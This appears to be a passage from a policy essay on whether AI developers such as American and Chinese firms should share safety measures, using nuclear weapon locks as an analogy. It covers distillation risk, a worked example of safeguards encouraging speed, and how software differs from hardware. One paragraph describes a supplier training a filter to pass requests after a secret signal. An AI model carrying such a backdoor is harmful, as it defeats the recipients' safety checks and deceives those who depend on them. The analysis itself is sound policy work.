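The risk of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers, could still limit what rival developers do together. Joint testing requires each side to ask the other's model many questions and record the answers, which someone could then use for training. A small test would probably reveal little, but a thorough one might need thousands of answers on the subjects where the model is strongest. To reduce this risk, each developer could test its own model and report only the scores, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

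Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may pass on the original model's skills without the separate filter that protected it. American developers therefore have some reason to want Chinese companies to have good filters, even if they object to how those companies obtained the skills.

### Whether safeguards would make rivals less careful

RAND warns that "seatbelts and brakes" for AI could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". If China's armed forces trusted their AI more, they might use it in weapons before it was reliable, and a failure could start a crisis. Critics had a similar concern about nuclear locks, which they feared would lead states to keep nuclear weapons ready for use.

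Some formal models support this worry. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues of a race to develop a powerful technology. They found that investing in safety can increase total risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also found particular danger when competitors are closely matched.

A simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. A developer gains 2 points for each unit of speed. At speed 1 it has a 1% chance of a serious accident, and that chance rises with the square of its speed. The developer would lose 100 points in an accident. A rival then offers it a safeguard that halves the chance of an accident at every speed.

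| Speed | Chance of accident without safeguard | Developer's expected gain | Chance of accident with safeguard | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 4% | 0 points | 2% | 2 points |
| 3 | 9% | −3 points | 4.5% | 1.5 points |

Without the safeguard, the developer does best at speed 1 and has a 1% chance of an accident. With it, the developer does best at speed 2, where the chance is 2%. The developer gains from the safeguard, but the risk to everyone else doubles. If outsiders would also lose 1,000 points in an accident, their expected loss rises from 10 points to 20.

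This happens only if fear of an accident limits the developer's speed. If a shortage of chips kept it at speed 1, the safeguard would halve the risk. Extra speed also has to remain profitable. If working twice as fast brought in few new customers, the developer would speed up only a little and the safeguard would still reduce the risk.

It is hard to tell how much fear of accidents slows the leading developers. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he worries more about competition than accidents. If Chinese leaders think the same way, withholding safeguards would do little to slow China and would leave its systems more dangerous. The objection to sharing is stronger for military AI, because commanders may refuse to use a weapon they cannot control.

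Sharing a safeguard that also improves the model could make the race closer by helping a rival catch up. Supporters of sharing can answer that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The risk of losing that lead is a good reason to withhold techniques that make models much more capable, but a weak reason to withhold a way of protecting weights, which does little to improve the model.

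### How software changes the problem

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make some safeguards easier to share. Nuclear locks were secret devices for a few governments, while private companies develop most AI safeguards and publish many of them. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer that publishes a safeguard can help every competitor at once, without anyone having to negotiate or admit to needing help. The Soviet Union could likewise use McNaughton's speech without asking for help, but China could not get a lock without asking for one.

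A company also cannot take back a published method once others have copied it, whereas the United States could have stopped supplying equipment to Russia at any time. Before publishing, the company therefore has to consider the least responsible developer who might use the method, as well as the rival it wants to help.

Some software is at least as hard to trust as hardware. Russian experts accepted an American inventory system after reading its code, but nobody can check a trained filter in the same way, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned weights. A supplier could train it to let certain requests through after a secret signal, and the recipient might never notice. A rival that wanted a filter would be safer training its own from a published method, just as Pakistan preferred to build its own locks.

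AI safeguards also go out of date faster than nuclear locks, so rivals cannot spend seven years building up to a sensitive subject, as American and Russian weapons scientists did. A seven-year-old filter would be of little use today because models and the methods of attacking them have changed. An old safeguard may be safe to share, as the old locks that China wanted were, but it is less likely than an old lock to be useful.

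The two kinds of AI safeguard also differ in how much a rival will want them. Just as governments usually want to control their own nuclear weapons, almost every developer wants its AI to do what the developer intends. A safeguard that stops a system from acting against its developer therefore appeals to rivals for much the same reason as a PAL. A misuse filter mainly protects outsiders, costs money to run and sometimes annoys customers by refusing harmless requests, so a competitor may decide not to use one even if another company gives it away.
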